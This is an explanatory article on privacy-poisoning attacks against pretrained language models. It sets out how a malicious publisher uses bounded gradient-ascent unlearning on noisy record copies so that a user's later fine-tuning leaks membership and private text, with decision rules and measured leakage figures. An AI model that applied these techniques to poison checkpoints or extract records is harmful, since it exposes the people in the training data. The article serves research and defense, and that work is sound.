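# Pretrained models poisoned to leak private data, and the part unlearning plays

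## Downloaded models, memorized data and unlearning

Privacy poisoning is an attack in which someone alters a pretrained machine-learning model before publishing it, so that a person who later trains it on private records ends up exposing those records. The attack relies on the now common practice of downloading a language model and adapting it instead of building one from scratch. It also relies on neural networks' tendency to memorize some of their individual training records along with the patterns those records share. An attacker can prepare the model using machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing chosen records from a trained model, and the victim may later use unlearning to honour a deletion request.

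### From publisher to deployed service

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to input. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights that others can download and train further. The publisher is whoever releases the checkpoint, and the user is whoever downloads it.

People mostly share checkpoints on hubs, websites where any registered account can upload a model. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known hub, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025, and theCUBE Research puts the number of public model repositories at 2.96 million by August 2026. The 200 most popular models account for about half of all downloads. Independent developers, many of whom compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, so a user looking for a famous model in a convenient form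 may well get it from an intermediary rather than its original maker.

Users often then fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. A hospital that wants software to draft discharge letters cannot afford to train a language model on a large share of the internet, but it can afford to train an existing model for a few passes over its own letters. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) notes that fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch and often gives better accuracy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face hub, found that supervised fine-tuning was the most popular way to derive one model from another, and that models made this way accounted for 21% of downloads. Some users train all the weights, while others use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights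 fixed.

Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forget to Flourish*, break the attack into seven steps. The attacker downloads a clean model, poisons it and releases it. The victim downloads the poisoned checkpoint, fine-tunes it on private records and opens the result to outside queries, for instance as a paid service. The attacker then queries the service to learn about the records. The victim never hands over any data, and the attacker never has access to the victim's dataset. Earlier work on privacy poisoning, by contrast, assumed that the attacker could write into the fine-tuning data, as the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Organisations usually curate such data closely but seldom inspect weights. Wen and colleagues argue that inspection would not help much, because nobody can in general work out a neural network's purpose from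 its parameters. Safer file formats address older risks of loading an unknown download but do not prevent this attack.

### How fine-tuning leaves traces of its records

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the real text. For a text x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and a model with weights θ, it is

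L(θ; x) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. A token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. (Many authors divide by the number of tokens, so that long and short texts are comparable.) Training repeats one small step:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; x)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it from the model's weights, scaled by a small learning rate η, makes the training text slightly more probable.

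Over many training steps, the loss on the private records falls for two reasons, which have very different implications for privacy. First, the model learns what the records have in common, such as the layout of a discharge letter, which also lowers the loss on letters it never trained on. Second, it fits details found in only one record. If a letter contains the randomly issued access code 7341, general knowledge of letters cannot predict those digits, so the loss on them can fall much below chance level only if the weights store the code in some form.

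In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented job applications in which each applicant had a portal number, computed from other details by a rule that the text never stated. When the rule was simple, the models learned it within a few passes and stored almost none of the numbers. When it was too hard to learn, the models tied each number to the applicant's name, which was the only way left to lower their loss. The study also found that this kind of memorization grows on small datasets and at high learning rates, and that it keeps growing long after the model has stopped improving on unseen text. Stopping training early removes much of it, but helps least with rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise ordinary text, and most personal information is of this kind. Research reviewed in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*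 (2026) also shows that models reproduce duplicated sequences much more often than unique ones.

Researchers call this storage memorization. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, defines it as a fact about the weights: a piece of training data is present there in some form, whether or not the model ever outputs it. A more formal version compares two imagined worlds. For a training example with input x and correct answer y, the memorization score that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work by Feldman is

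Pr[a model trained with the example answers y] − Pr[a model trained without it answers y]

Their example is a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model may well answer "chair" if it was trained on that photograph and almost certainly will not otherwise, so the score is high.

### Membership inference and data extraction

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose an addiction clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes, and an attacker has a note about a named person but doesn't know where it came from. The attacker submits the note and finds an average loss of 1.2 per token, while similar notes score around 2.5. The note was probably in the training data, so the person was probably a patient. That is private information, even though the attacker has learned no new text. The records an attacker wants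 to test in this way are called the challenge set.

Using a loss cut-off to decide whether a text was in the training data produces many mistakes, because some texts are easy for any model. Better attacks compare the fine-tuned model with a reference model that never saw the private data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses the checkpoint from before fine-tuning as the reference, and looks at the tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. If the record was in the fine-tuning data, the probability of the correct token tends to have risen even at those positions. The attack needs no training and only one pass through each model. A malicious publisher already has the right reference, because they made the checkpoint that the victim fine-tuned.

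In data extraction, the attacker makes a model reproduce training text that the attacker did not fully have. Someone who knows that a letter begins "Dear Ms Olsen, your new access code is" can submit those words and see whether the model continues with 7341. Extraction requires memorization, but not everything a model has memorized will come out. For ordinary prose, Cooper gives the accepted minimum as a match of 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, since shorter matches may be stock phrases. The prompt must also not contain the answer. An access code is much shorter, so the evidence has to come from how hard the code is to guess. One common test ranks the true value among decoys of the same kind.

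Membership attacks score each record, and the attacker chooses the score above which a record is called a member. Two metrics summarize the results. TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%) is the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack that finds 300 members while wrongly flagging 10 non-members scores 30%, and random guessing scores 1%. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 50% for random guessing.

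An attack's performance on its most likely matches can differ from its average performance, and is usually a better measure of harm. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran the simple loss test on an image classifier and found it right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. An attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC barely above 50%, but it is still a serious breach for the people it identifies.

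Ilić and colleagues explain that fine-tuned models score far worse on these measures than pretrained ones because pretraining makes a few passes over an enormous corpus, while fine-tuning may make several over a small one. The fine-tuning method also matters a great deal. On the same news articles and small model, GPT-2, their attack found 82.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA. On another dataset, their attack found 66.3% and the best earlier attack found 17.5%, so a low score from a weak attack is poor evidence of safety.

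### Removing records after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen records had not been in its training data. The chosen records are the forget set, and the rest are the retained records. Much of the early research responded to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. Privacy requests only require removing the influence of the forget set, but developers have since applied the word "unlearning" to broader aims, such as removing dangerous knowledge or an author's style. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these are a separate problem, because they require removing a whole concept, including what the model learned about it from examples outside the forget set.

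Exact unlearning retrains the model without the forget set. In practice, a user who fine-tuned a downloaded model goes back to the downloaded checkpoint and fine-tunes again on the retained records. This is guaranteed to remove whatever the forget set contributed during the user's own fine-tuning, but it takes a lot of compute if the model is large or deletion requests arrive often. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a partial remedy in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. The developer splits the data in advance and saves intermediate checkpoints, so that retraining can restart from one that the forget set never influenced.

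Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights instead, aiming for a model close to the one retraining would have produced. Closeness is judged between probability distributions, because training involves random choices and two retraining runs give slightly different weights. A model retrained without the forget set can often still predict an ordinary record from that set quite well, because it has learned from similar records. A properly unlearned model should do the same, so unlearning doesn't require the model to fail on the forget set.

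The simplest approximate method, gradient ascent, is the training step with its sign reversed:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ; forget set)

Each step of gradient ascent makes the chosen text less probable. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, introduced it for unlearning on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. Larger models lost little general ability, although removing many passages at once did more damage than removing them in batches. However, Qiu and colleagues say such simple methods often harm a model's general ability because most tokens in a forget set are ordinary words. The method also has no natural stopping point, so somebody has to decide when the loss is high enough.

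Anyone who holds a model's weights can run gradient ascent on any text, whether or not the model trained on it. An attacker can therefore use this unlearning method to poison a model.

### Two orders of events

Unlearning and a poisoned checkpoint can combine in two ways. In one, the publisher applies unlearning before release, and the user's fine-tuning then causes the leak. Rashid and colleagues have demonstrated this attack on language models. The user in their experiments never unlearns anything, so avoiding unlearning would not protect the user.

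In the reverse order, the user downloads a poisoned checkpoint, fine-tunes it, and later runs unlearning to satisfy a deletion request, which triggers a leak planted by the publisher. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published demonstration of this with a poisoned checkpoint as the cause. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that responds to a trigger, which stays dormant until somebody runs unlearning, but it causes misbehaviour rather than exposing records. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that even without a planted attack, unlearning can make retained records easier to identify as members of the training set. If the reverse order did prove workable, it would be hard to catch, because a privacy test at launch would come before the unlearning that triggers the leak.

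### What the attacker may have

The attacker can change every weight in the checkpoint before release. Wen and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows candidate records, such as proprietary documents that a competitor may have used, and has some ordinary data to keep the model useful enough for people to adopt. For extraction, Rashid and colleagues assume that the attacker knows only the opening words of each record. The attacker does not control how the user fine-tunes the model in either study.

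An attacker's access after fine-tuning varies more. An attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights, perhaps because the user publishes them, can inspect them and compute any loss. Feng and Tramèr use this setting for a related attack that reconstructs training examples. A service that returns loss values or token probabilities gives less access, but enough for the membership tests above. If a service returns only text, the attacker cannot read off a loss, but extraction can still work because it needs only a prompt and a reply. Unlearning can also help an attacker who had access to the model both before and after the deletion. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025) shows that comparing the two versions can help recover deleted text, even when the developer retrained from scratch.

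## How unlearning before release makes fine-tuning leak

In the attack Rashid and colleagues published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025, the publisher changes the checkpoint once, before anyone downloads it.

### The challenge set and its noisy copies

The publisher starts with a normal pretrained model and a challenge set. For membership inference, the challenge set contains complete records, such as patient letters, that a user may later train on. The publisher doesn't know which of these records will end up in the user's fine-tuning data, so it treats them all alike. Any systematic difference that later appears between the records the user trained on (members) and the rest (non-members) must therefore come from the user's fine-tuning.

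The publisher then makes a noisy copy of every record. Character noise inserts, deletes and swaps random characters, while word noise inserts, deletes and replaces random words. For example, if an invented record reads "Anna Berg was admitted on 4 March with chest pain", character noise might turn it into "Ana Berg was admtited on 4 Marchh with chest pain", and word noise might turn it into "Anna Berg was window on 4 March chest slowly pain".

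The copies must still resemble the originals. When Rashid and colleagues increased the amount of character noise, the attack grew stronger up to a point and then weakened. They attributed the weakening to heavily damaged copies losing their connection with the real records. Word noise kept strengthening the attack at higher levels, but it also did more harm to the model's general ability.

### Raising the loss within a limit

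Next, the publisher runs gradient ascent on the noisy copies. If the publisher simply kept going, the model would eventually produce poor text of every kind. Few people would adopt it, and those who tried it would see that something was wrong. Rashid and colleagues therefore add a constraint and call the result bounded unlearning:

θ′ = θ₀ + η ∇L(θ₀; D′), subject to L(θ′; D*) ≤ c

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, D′ for the noisy copies, and D* for a sample of ordinary text from Wikipedia. The ceiling c limits the model's loss on D*. The publisher can raise the loss on the noisy copies only as far as this ceiling allows, whereas plain gradient ascent has no stopping point. The constraint also makes the poisoning hard to notice, because a user who tests a downloaded model on ordinary text measures much the same thing that the publisher preserved. However, the ceiling applies only to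 average loss over one sample of text, so the model can still change considerably elsewhere.

Jang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the exact passages that somebody wanted removed, to stop attackers from extracting them. Rashid and colleagues use it for the opposite purpose, to make a model expose the records that a user later trains it on. Only the publisher runs unlearning, using corrupted copies of the records before the user trains on the real ones. The original model need not have seen these records, so this isn't forgetting in the usual sense.

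### Why the publisher expects more overfitting

A model overfits when it does better on its training records than on new records of the same kind. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, measure this as a difference between two average losses:

R = average loss on new records − average loss on training records

They also proved that this difference leads directly to leakage. Suppose the loss can never exceed B. An attacker divides a record's loss by B and calls the record a non-member with that probability. On average, this attack's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by exactly R/B. A publisher who can make the user's model overfit more will therefore learn more about who was in the data, even with a very simple test.

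Rashid and colleagues look for a way to increase overfitting by starting from data augmentation, a standard way to reduce it. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, so that the model can't rely on the exact form of each one. They cite *EDA*, in which Wei and Zou (2019) replaced words with synonyms and inserted, swapped and deleted words at random. Random deletion, for instance, turned a sentence about a "superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" into one about a "superior human out on the roads of life". Overfitting tends to be worst with small datasets, and across five text-classification tasks these edits raised average accuracy by 3.0 percentage points with 500 training examples but by only 0.8 points with the full datasets.

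Rashid and colleagues then reason that if training on noisy copies reduces overfitting, training in reverse on them (gradient ascent) should increase it. Augmentation can be pictured as teaching a model to give some probability to texts similar to each record, and gradient ascent as lowering the probability of all those texts. When the user later fine-tunes on the exact record, its probability may rise more than that of similar texts.

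Rashid and colleagues don't prove this intuition, but they offer histograms of members' and non-members' losses as evidence. Before fine-tuning, the two groups overlap too closely to be separated by loss. Fine-tuning the clean checkpoint lowers the members' losses, but it also lowers the non-members', because the two kinds of record resemble each other. Fine-tuning the poisoned checkpoint lowers the members' losses further and widens the gap between the groups.

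### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern in those histograms. They are average losses per token on two similar patient letters. The user fine-tunes on one letter (the member) but not the other (the non-member).

| Checkpoint | Letter | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Member | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Clean | Non-member | 3.0 | 2.2 |
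| Poisoned | Member | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Poisoned | Non-member | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning the clean checkpoint lowers the loss on both letters, but only slightly more on the member. The gap is 0.3, which is too small to be much use if the losses on ordinary letters differ by 0.5 or more.

The poisoning raises the loss on both letters to 3.6, since the publisher treated their noisy copies in the same way. The loss on ordinary text might rise only from 2.4 to 2.5, under the ceiling of 2.6, so the checkpoint still looks normal. When the user fine-tunes as before, the loss on the non-member letter returns to 2.2, but the loss on the member letter drops to 1.3, so the gap is now 0.9. The model now gives a typical token of the member letter a probability of about 27%, compared with 15% with the clean checkpoint. For the non-member letter, the probability is 11% in both cases.

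Yeom and colleagues' result implies that if these gaps held on average across all the letters, and no loss could be higher than 6, the crude attack's true-positive rate would exceed its false-positive rate by 5 percentage points on the clean checkpoint and 15 on the poisoned one. More careful attacks would do better on both checkpoints.

### How the publisher decides which records were members

Once the service is open, the publisher submits each record in the challenge set and reads its loss. Rashid and colleagues describe three rules for turning these losses into decisions, each using a cut-off τ that the publisher chooses.

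**Loss threshold.** The publisher calls a record x a member if its loss on the fine-tuned model is low enough:

L(θ_ft; x) < τ

With a cut-off of 1.8, this rule gets both letters right on the poisoned checkpoint (losses of 1.3 and 2.2). On the clean checkpoint it misses the member, whose loss is 1.9. The rule needs no other data or model, but a letter made almost entirely of standard phrases might have a loss of 1.2 even if it was never in the training data.

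**Comparison with auxiliary non-members.** Before release, the publisher picks a set of auxiliary texts that the user will not train on. The publisher has to choose them this early because the poisoning step runs gradient ascent on these texts as well as on the noisy copies. After fine-tuning, their losses on the model show what losses to expect from non-members. The publisher works out where a challenge record's loss would rank among them, and calls the record a member if its loss doesn't fit. Suppose 100 auxiliary letters have losses between 1.7 and 3.1. The member's loss of 1.3 is below all of them, while the non-member's loss of 2.2 is within their range. The comparison is fair only if the auxiliary texts resemble the challenge records. If the publisher compared patient letters with news articles, a low loss might only mean that the user had trained on letters of some kind.

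**Change from the original model.** The publisher still has the clean model from before the poisoning, θ_pre, and can measure how far each record has moved from it:

|L(θ_ft; x) − L(θ_pre; x)| ≥ τ

In the example, the member's loss falls from 3.0 to 1.3, a change of 1.7, and the non-member's falls from 3.0 to 2.2, a change of 0.8. A cut-off of 1.2 separates them. Without poisoning, the changes would have been 1.1 and 0.8, and the same cut-off would have missed the member. The publisher also correctly leaves out the letter full of standard phrases if its loss was already 1.6 on the original model, because it has then changed by only 0.4. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a non-member whose loss ended up far above its original value, because fine-tuning had not undone the poisoning, would count as a member.

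### Changing the method to extract text

For data extraction, the publisher knows only how each record begins, so it has no full record to corrupt. It joins each known opening to a false continuation and runs bounded unlearning on the result. The rest of the procedure is the same until the service goes live, when the publisher submits the real opening and reads what the model writes next.

Rashid and colleagues make the false continuations either by stringing random words together or by having the original model complete the opening. For the opening "Dear Ms Olsen, your new access code is", the random version might be "lantern over quietly seventeen", and the model's version might be "ready for collection at the front desk". In the user's fine-tuning data, the letter continues with the real code, 7341.

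In Rashid and colleagues' tests, the model-generated continuations generally worked better. A plausible reason is that these are the answers an unpoisoned model would be most likely to give. Making them less probable removes the main alternatives to the true continuation, so a modest amount of memorization may be enough for the model to output the code. Suppressing random words has much less effect because they were never likely answers. Rashid and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they justify the extraction attack by the same general argument about overfitting.

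Every opening used in the extraction experiments came from a record in the fine-tuning data. The experiments therefore measure how often the publisher can recover the rest of a record known to be there. A real publisher guessing openings would also have to tell real records from made-up ones in the model's replies.

### What the explanation leaves open

The argument from data augmentation is weaker than it appears. Wei and Zou tested small classifiers trained from scratch, and they warned that their method might not substantially improve pretrained models, the kind this attack poisons. Classifiers also learn a different task from language models. A film review with a few words missing is still positive or negative, so a classifier can learn the right label from a damaged copy. A language model has no separate label and learns to predict the text itself, so training it on a noisy copy teaches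 it to predict the noise.

Augmentation doesn't reliably protect privacy either. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, trained image classifiers with several kinds of augmentation and ran a strong membership attack on each. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference. On one standard dataset, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 8.2% of members without the noise and 8.3% with it. Some other kinds of augmentation reduced leakage, though one of these increased it on some datasets. The gap between training and test accuracy was a poor guide to leakage across these models. Its correlation with leakage on the same dataset was only 0.22, compared with 0.71 when measured with a weaker attack of the kind used in earlier research. These results are for images, so they don't refute the argument about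 text, but they show that noise, overfitting and leakage don't always rise and fall together.

Even if augmentation worked as hoped, reversing it would not necessarily have the opposite effect. Augmentation mixes the noisy copies with the originals in the same training run. In the attack, gradient ascent ends before fine-tuning begins, so the user's training could in principle erase its effects.

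Another possible explanation doesn't involve augmentation. *Truth Serum* (2022), which studied attackers who can add examples to the training data, argues that an attacker should maximize a record's influence, meaning how much the model changes when the record is included. Making the model memorize the record doesn't help, because the model will then have memorized it whether or not the victim trained on it. In one example, an unpoisoned classifier was more than 99.9% confident in the correct label for a picture of a ship, whether or not it had trained on the picture. After the attacker added 16 copies with a wrong label, confidence in the correct label ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% when the training data included the correctly labelled picture, and from 0% to 2.4% when it didn't. The poisoning made the model much worse at recognising the ship, which made it much easier to detect whether the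 picture was in the training data.

Bounded unlearning may work in a similar way. It starts every challenge record at a high loss, and the user's fine-tuning then lowers the loss more for members than for non-members. Wen and colleagues give this as their reason for raising the loss on the target records directly. However, it explains only part of what Rashid and colleagues observed. A high starting loss alone should leave non-members with a higher loss than usual, but it doesn't explain why members finish with a lower loss than they do on a clean checkpoint. The larger gradients from a high loss could make the members' loss fall faster at first, but that advantage should shrink as the loss comes down.

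The explanation also does not easily account for a result from Wen and colleagues. Raising the loss on the records themselves worked well for image models but brought no comparable gain for language models, perhaps because language models cannot easily reach such high losses. Rashid and colleagues raised the loss on noisy copies instead and reported clear gains. Neither group explains why noisy copies should work better than the originals. Researchers could test this directly by poisoning the same language model in three ways, using the exact records, the noisy copies and unrelated text, and then fine-tuning each version on the same data. The closest existing evidence comes from the experiment with different amounts of character noise. The attack weakened when the copies no longer resembled the records, which suggests that it depends on what the publisher unlearns and not only on general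 damage to the model.

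## How much the unlearning-based attack leaked in tests

Rashid and colleagues tested their attack on two open language models, Meta's Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned clean and poisoned checkpoints on the same data and attacked both. The results for the clean checkpoints show how much data would leak without a malicious publisher.

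### Models, data and training

One dataset consisted of 20,000 abstracts of news articles. The other was Wikipedia text into which the researchers inserted 1,000 records of personal data such as addresses, phone numbers and passwords. These records were probably invented, although the researchers call them real-life data, because Ai4Privacy, the organisation that publishes them, advertises its collection of more than 2 million records as synthetic. Invented details can still test memorization fairly, though they may be more uniform than those in real hospital letters.

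The tests used full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA (LoRA applied to a model stored at 4 bits per weight) on Llama-2, and only full fine-tuning on GPT-Neo. Training lasted at most five passes over the data, with early stopping to limit overfitting.

The poisoning required little training. Rashid and colleagues ran gradient ascent for at most five passes, in batches of 32, at one-twentieth of the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning. With 1,000 challenge records, five passes come to about 160 updates. By default, the noise altered 10% of the characters or 30% of the words in each record.

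### Membership inference after full fine-tuning

The challenge set for membership inference held 500 members and 500 non-members. The table gives the results for fully fine-tuned Llama-2, using word noise for the poisoned checkpoints. Character noise gave similar results.

| Checkpoint and decision rule | News: AUC | News: TPR at 1% FPR | Personal data: AUC | Personal data: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
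| Clean, loss threshold | 79.5% | 8.2% | 77.9% | 4.8% |
| Clean, change from original model | 81.0% | 1.6% | 84.8% | 19.2% |
| Poisoned, loss threshold | 84.8% | 21.4% | 87.9% | 16.2% |
| Poisoned, auxiliary non-members | 87.0% | 23.4% | 89.6% | 20.2% |
| Poisoned, change from original model | 88.4% | 2.4% | 95.7% | 61.6% |

Poisoning had its largest effect on personal data, when the attacker measured how far each record's loss had moved from its value on the original model. It raised the AUC of this method from 84.8% to 95.7%, and its TPR at 1% FPR from 19.2% to 61.6%. At that false positive rate, the attacker identified 308 of the 500 members with poisoning and 96 without it, wrongly flagging five non-members in both cases.

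Rashid and colleagues report an AUC gain of 11 to 18 percentage points. They get 18 by comparing the poisoned checkpoint under this rule with the clean checkpoint under the plain loss threshold. Changing the rule adds 7 points even without poisoning, so 11 points is the fairer estimate of what the poisoning contributed.

On news, the same rule had the highest AUC but found only 2.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A handful of non-member abstracts must have changed more than almost every member did. The plain loss threshold was much better at this end of the scale, and poisoning raised its TPR from 8.2% to 21.4%. A publisher would therefore have to choose a rule that suits the data, without knowing which records are members. (In the Rashid and colleagues rerun of Wen and colleagues' attack on the news data, the AUC was 76.6%, no better than on a clean checkpoint.)

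The rule based on auxiliary non-members may add less than it appears to in the table. A record's rank among the auxiliary losses rises with its own loss, so on any one model this rule and the loss threshold should rank the records almost identically and have nearly the same AUC. The gains of about 2 points probably come from the change in poisoning, which also runs gradient ascent on the auxiliary texts, or from chance variation between training runs.

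GPT-Neo showed a similar pattern. On personal data, poisoning raised the AUC of the change-based rule from 90.6% to 94.9% and its TPR at 1% FPR from 24.2% to 51.0%. Rashid and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo may generally score lower because it is smaller, and larger models memorize more. But under this rule the clean GPT-Neo leaked more personal data than the clean Llama-2, so size can't fully explain the difference.

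With the change-based rule, Rashid and colleagues got their best results for character noise at 30%, and results for word noise kept improving up to 50%. These levels worked better than the defaults, so the main results may understate what a publisher could achieve by rehearsing the attack on similar data and tuning the noise.

### How many accusations would be correct

Half of the records in these tests were members, but members may make up a much smaller share of a real publisher's candidate list. Suppose the publisher has 10,000 candidate records and the user trained on 100 of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members. On the poisoned checkpoint, it also flags about 62 of the 100 members, so about 38% of the flagged records are members. On the clean checkpoint, it flags about 19 members, so the share is about 16%.

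More generally, if a share π of the candidates are members, then

share of accusations that are correct = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The next table applies this formula to the results for personal data on Llama-2, using the change-based rule at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Members among the candidates | Correct accusations, clean checkpoint | Correct accusations, poisoned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
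| 1 in 2 | 95% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 6% |

Poisoning makes little difference to how reliable an accusation is when half of the candidates are members, but it lets the attacker find three times as many of them. When members are rare, poisoning makes each accusation two to three times as likely to be correct, though most are still wrong. Even so, someone whose apparent chance of being an addiction clinic's patient rises from 1% to 38% has lost a good deal of privacy.

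These percentages are also rough, because a 1% false-positive rate among 500 non-members means only five false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. In the 1-in-100 case on the poisoned checkpoint, the share of correct accusations could then be anywhere from about 21% to 65%. The example also assumes that the attack works as well with 10,000 candidates as it did with 1,000. Poisoning for ten times as many records under the same ceiling on ordinary loss might weaken the effect on each one.

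Rashid and colleagues also report that, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, poisoning raised the TPR on personal data from 9.8% to 30.6% (again for word noise and the change-based rule). But 0.1% of 500 non-members is half a record, so these TPRs measure how many members the attack finds before its first false alarm. A cut-off chosen that way would wrongly flag about 0.2% of new non-members on average, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. The figures support the claim that poisoning lets the attacker identify more people with high confidence, but they can't show that the attack makes only one mistake per thousand non-members.

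One entry in the results must be an error. For LoRA on news, the attack reportedly found 0.3% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate but only 0.2% at 1%, and allowing more false positives can't reduce the number of members found. The mistake is too small to affect the main findings, and the other figures in the AAAI version match those in the longer version from August 2024.

### Extracting text from known openings

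In the extraction tests, the attacker had the first 20% of each of 500 records from the fine-tuning data and tried to recover the rest. The table shows how many attempts succeeded when the publisher poisoned the checkpoint with model-generated false continuations.

| Model and fine-tuning method | News, clean | News, poisoned | Personal data, clean | Personal data, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
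| Llama-2, full | 93 | 177 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-Neo, full | 79 | 120 | 42 | 103 |
| Llama-2, LoRA | 6 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-2, QLoRA | 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

With full fine-tuning, poisoning nearly doubled the number of news abstracts recovered from Llama-2 and quadrupled the number of personal-data records. Poisoning with continuations made of random words had a smaller effect, with 124 abstracts and 15 personal records recovered. GPT-Neo leaked far more personal records than the larger Llama-2, with or without poisoning, which is further evidence that model size alone doesn't explain the differences.

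Some of the news abstracts may have leaked because Llama-2 had already seen the articles during pretraining. Rashid and colleagues don't report how many abstracts the model leaked before fine-tuning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies a different poisoning attack, includes this check to separate earlier memorization from leakage caused by fine-tuning. Without it, we can't attribute all 93 successes on the clean checkpoint to fine-tuning, although the rise to 177 still suggests that poisoning had an effect.

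The size of the improvement also depends on the decoding method, the procedure for selecting the model's output. In their main tests, Rashid and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several possible continuations at once, in this case five, and returns the most probable one. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, poisoning raised the count from 46 to 111 on news and from 11 to 29 on personal data. With a beam of three, the personal-data count rose from 15 to 28. The fourfold increase at a beam of five is therefore partly due to an unusually low starting count of 8. Poisoning increased extraction under every decoding method tested, but on personal data the poisoned checkpoint never leaked more than 34 of the 500 records.

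An attacker who knows more of a record can recover the rest more often. On the poisoned Llama-2, Rashid and colleagues varied how much of each record the attacker knew:

| Share of the record known | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News abstracts recovered | 95 | 177 | 208 | 259 | 326 |
| Personal-data records recovered | 11 | 32 | 51 | 57 | 72 |

A longer opening gives the model more context and leaves less text to recover, so the counts alone overstate the attacker's gain. In a name-and-address record, for example, the half the attacker already knows might include the street.

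Repetition in the fine-tuning data had a much larger effect:

| Copies of each record | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News abstracts recovered | 177 | 268 | 349 | 457 | 466 |
| Personal-data records recovered | 32 | 107 | 245 | 402 | 430 |

The attacker recovered 86% of the personal-data records when each appeared 15 times, and 6% when each appeared once. Duplicates are common in real data, since a hospital, for example, may paste the same paragraph into several letters about one patient. Rashid and colleagues don't give matching counts for a clean checkpoint in either experiment. Repetition increases memorization in ordinary models too, so these results don't show how much of the rise came from poisoning.

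### LoRA reduced leakage but did not stop the attack

With LoRA, the attack on personal data became much weaker. With word noise and the change-based rule, poisoning raised the AUC from 69.2% to 75.8% and the TPR at 1% FPR from 7.4% to 10.6%. QLoRA gave almost the same results after poisoning, with an AUC of 75.8% and a TPR of 9.6%. Some variants gained nothing from poisoning. For example, with a plain loss threshold and word noise, the AUC under LoRA was 62.7% on the clean checkpoint and 62.4% on the poisoned one.

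LoRA reduced the effect of the poisoning less on news. The AUC of the change-based rule rose by 6.4 points, from 74.6% to 81.1%, compared with 7.4 points under full fine-tuning. The TPR at a 1% false-positive rate stayed below 1%, but this rule had also performed badly on that measure under full fine-tuning.

In these tests, the choice of fine-tuning method often mattered more than whether the checkpoint was poisoned. On personal data, an attacker using the change-based rule found 10.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when the user applied LoRA to a poisoned Llama-2, but 19.2% when the user fully fine-tuned a clean one. The difference was even greater for news extraction, which succeeded 18 times on the poisoned LoRA model and 93 times on the clean, fully fine-tuned one. The LoRA user lost little accuracy, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 9.13 on the personal-data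 set, against 9.15 for the clean, fully fine-tuned model. LoRA leaked less because it tends to memorize less under these training settings. The benefit might be smaller with longer training or heavily duplicated data.

### How well the poisoning stays hidden

Rashid and colleagues judge both the model's usefulness and the attack's stealth by perplexity on held-out text after fine-tuning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A value of 9 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely tokens.

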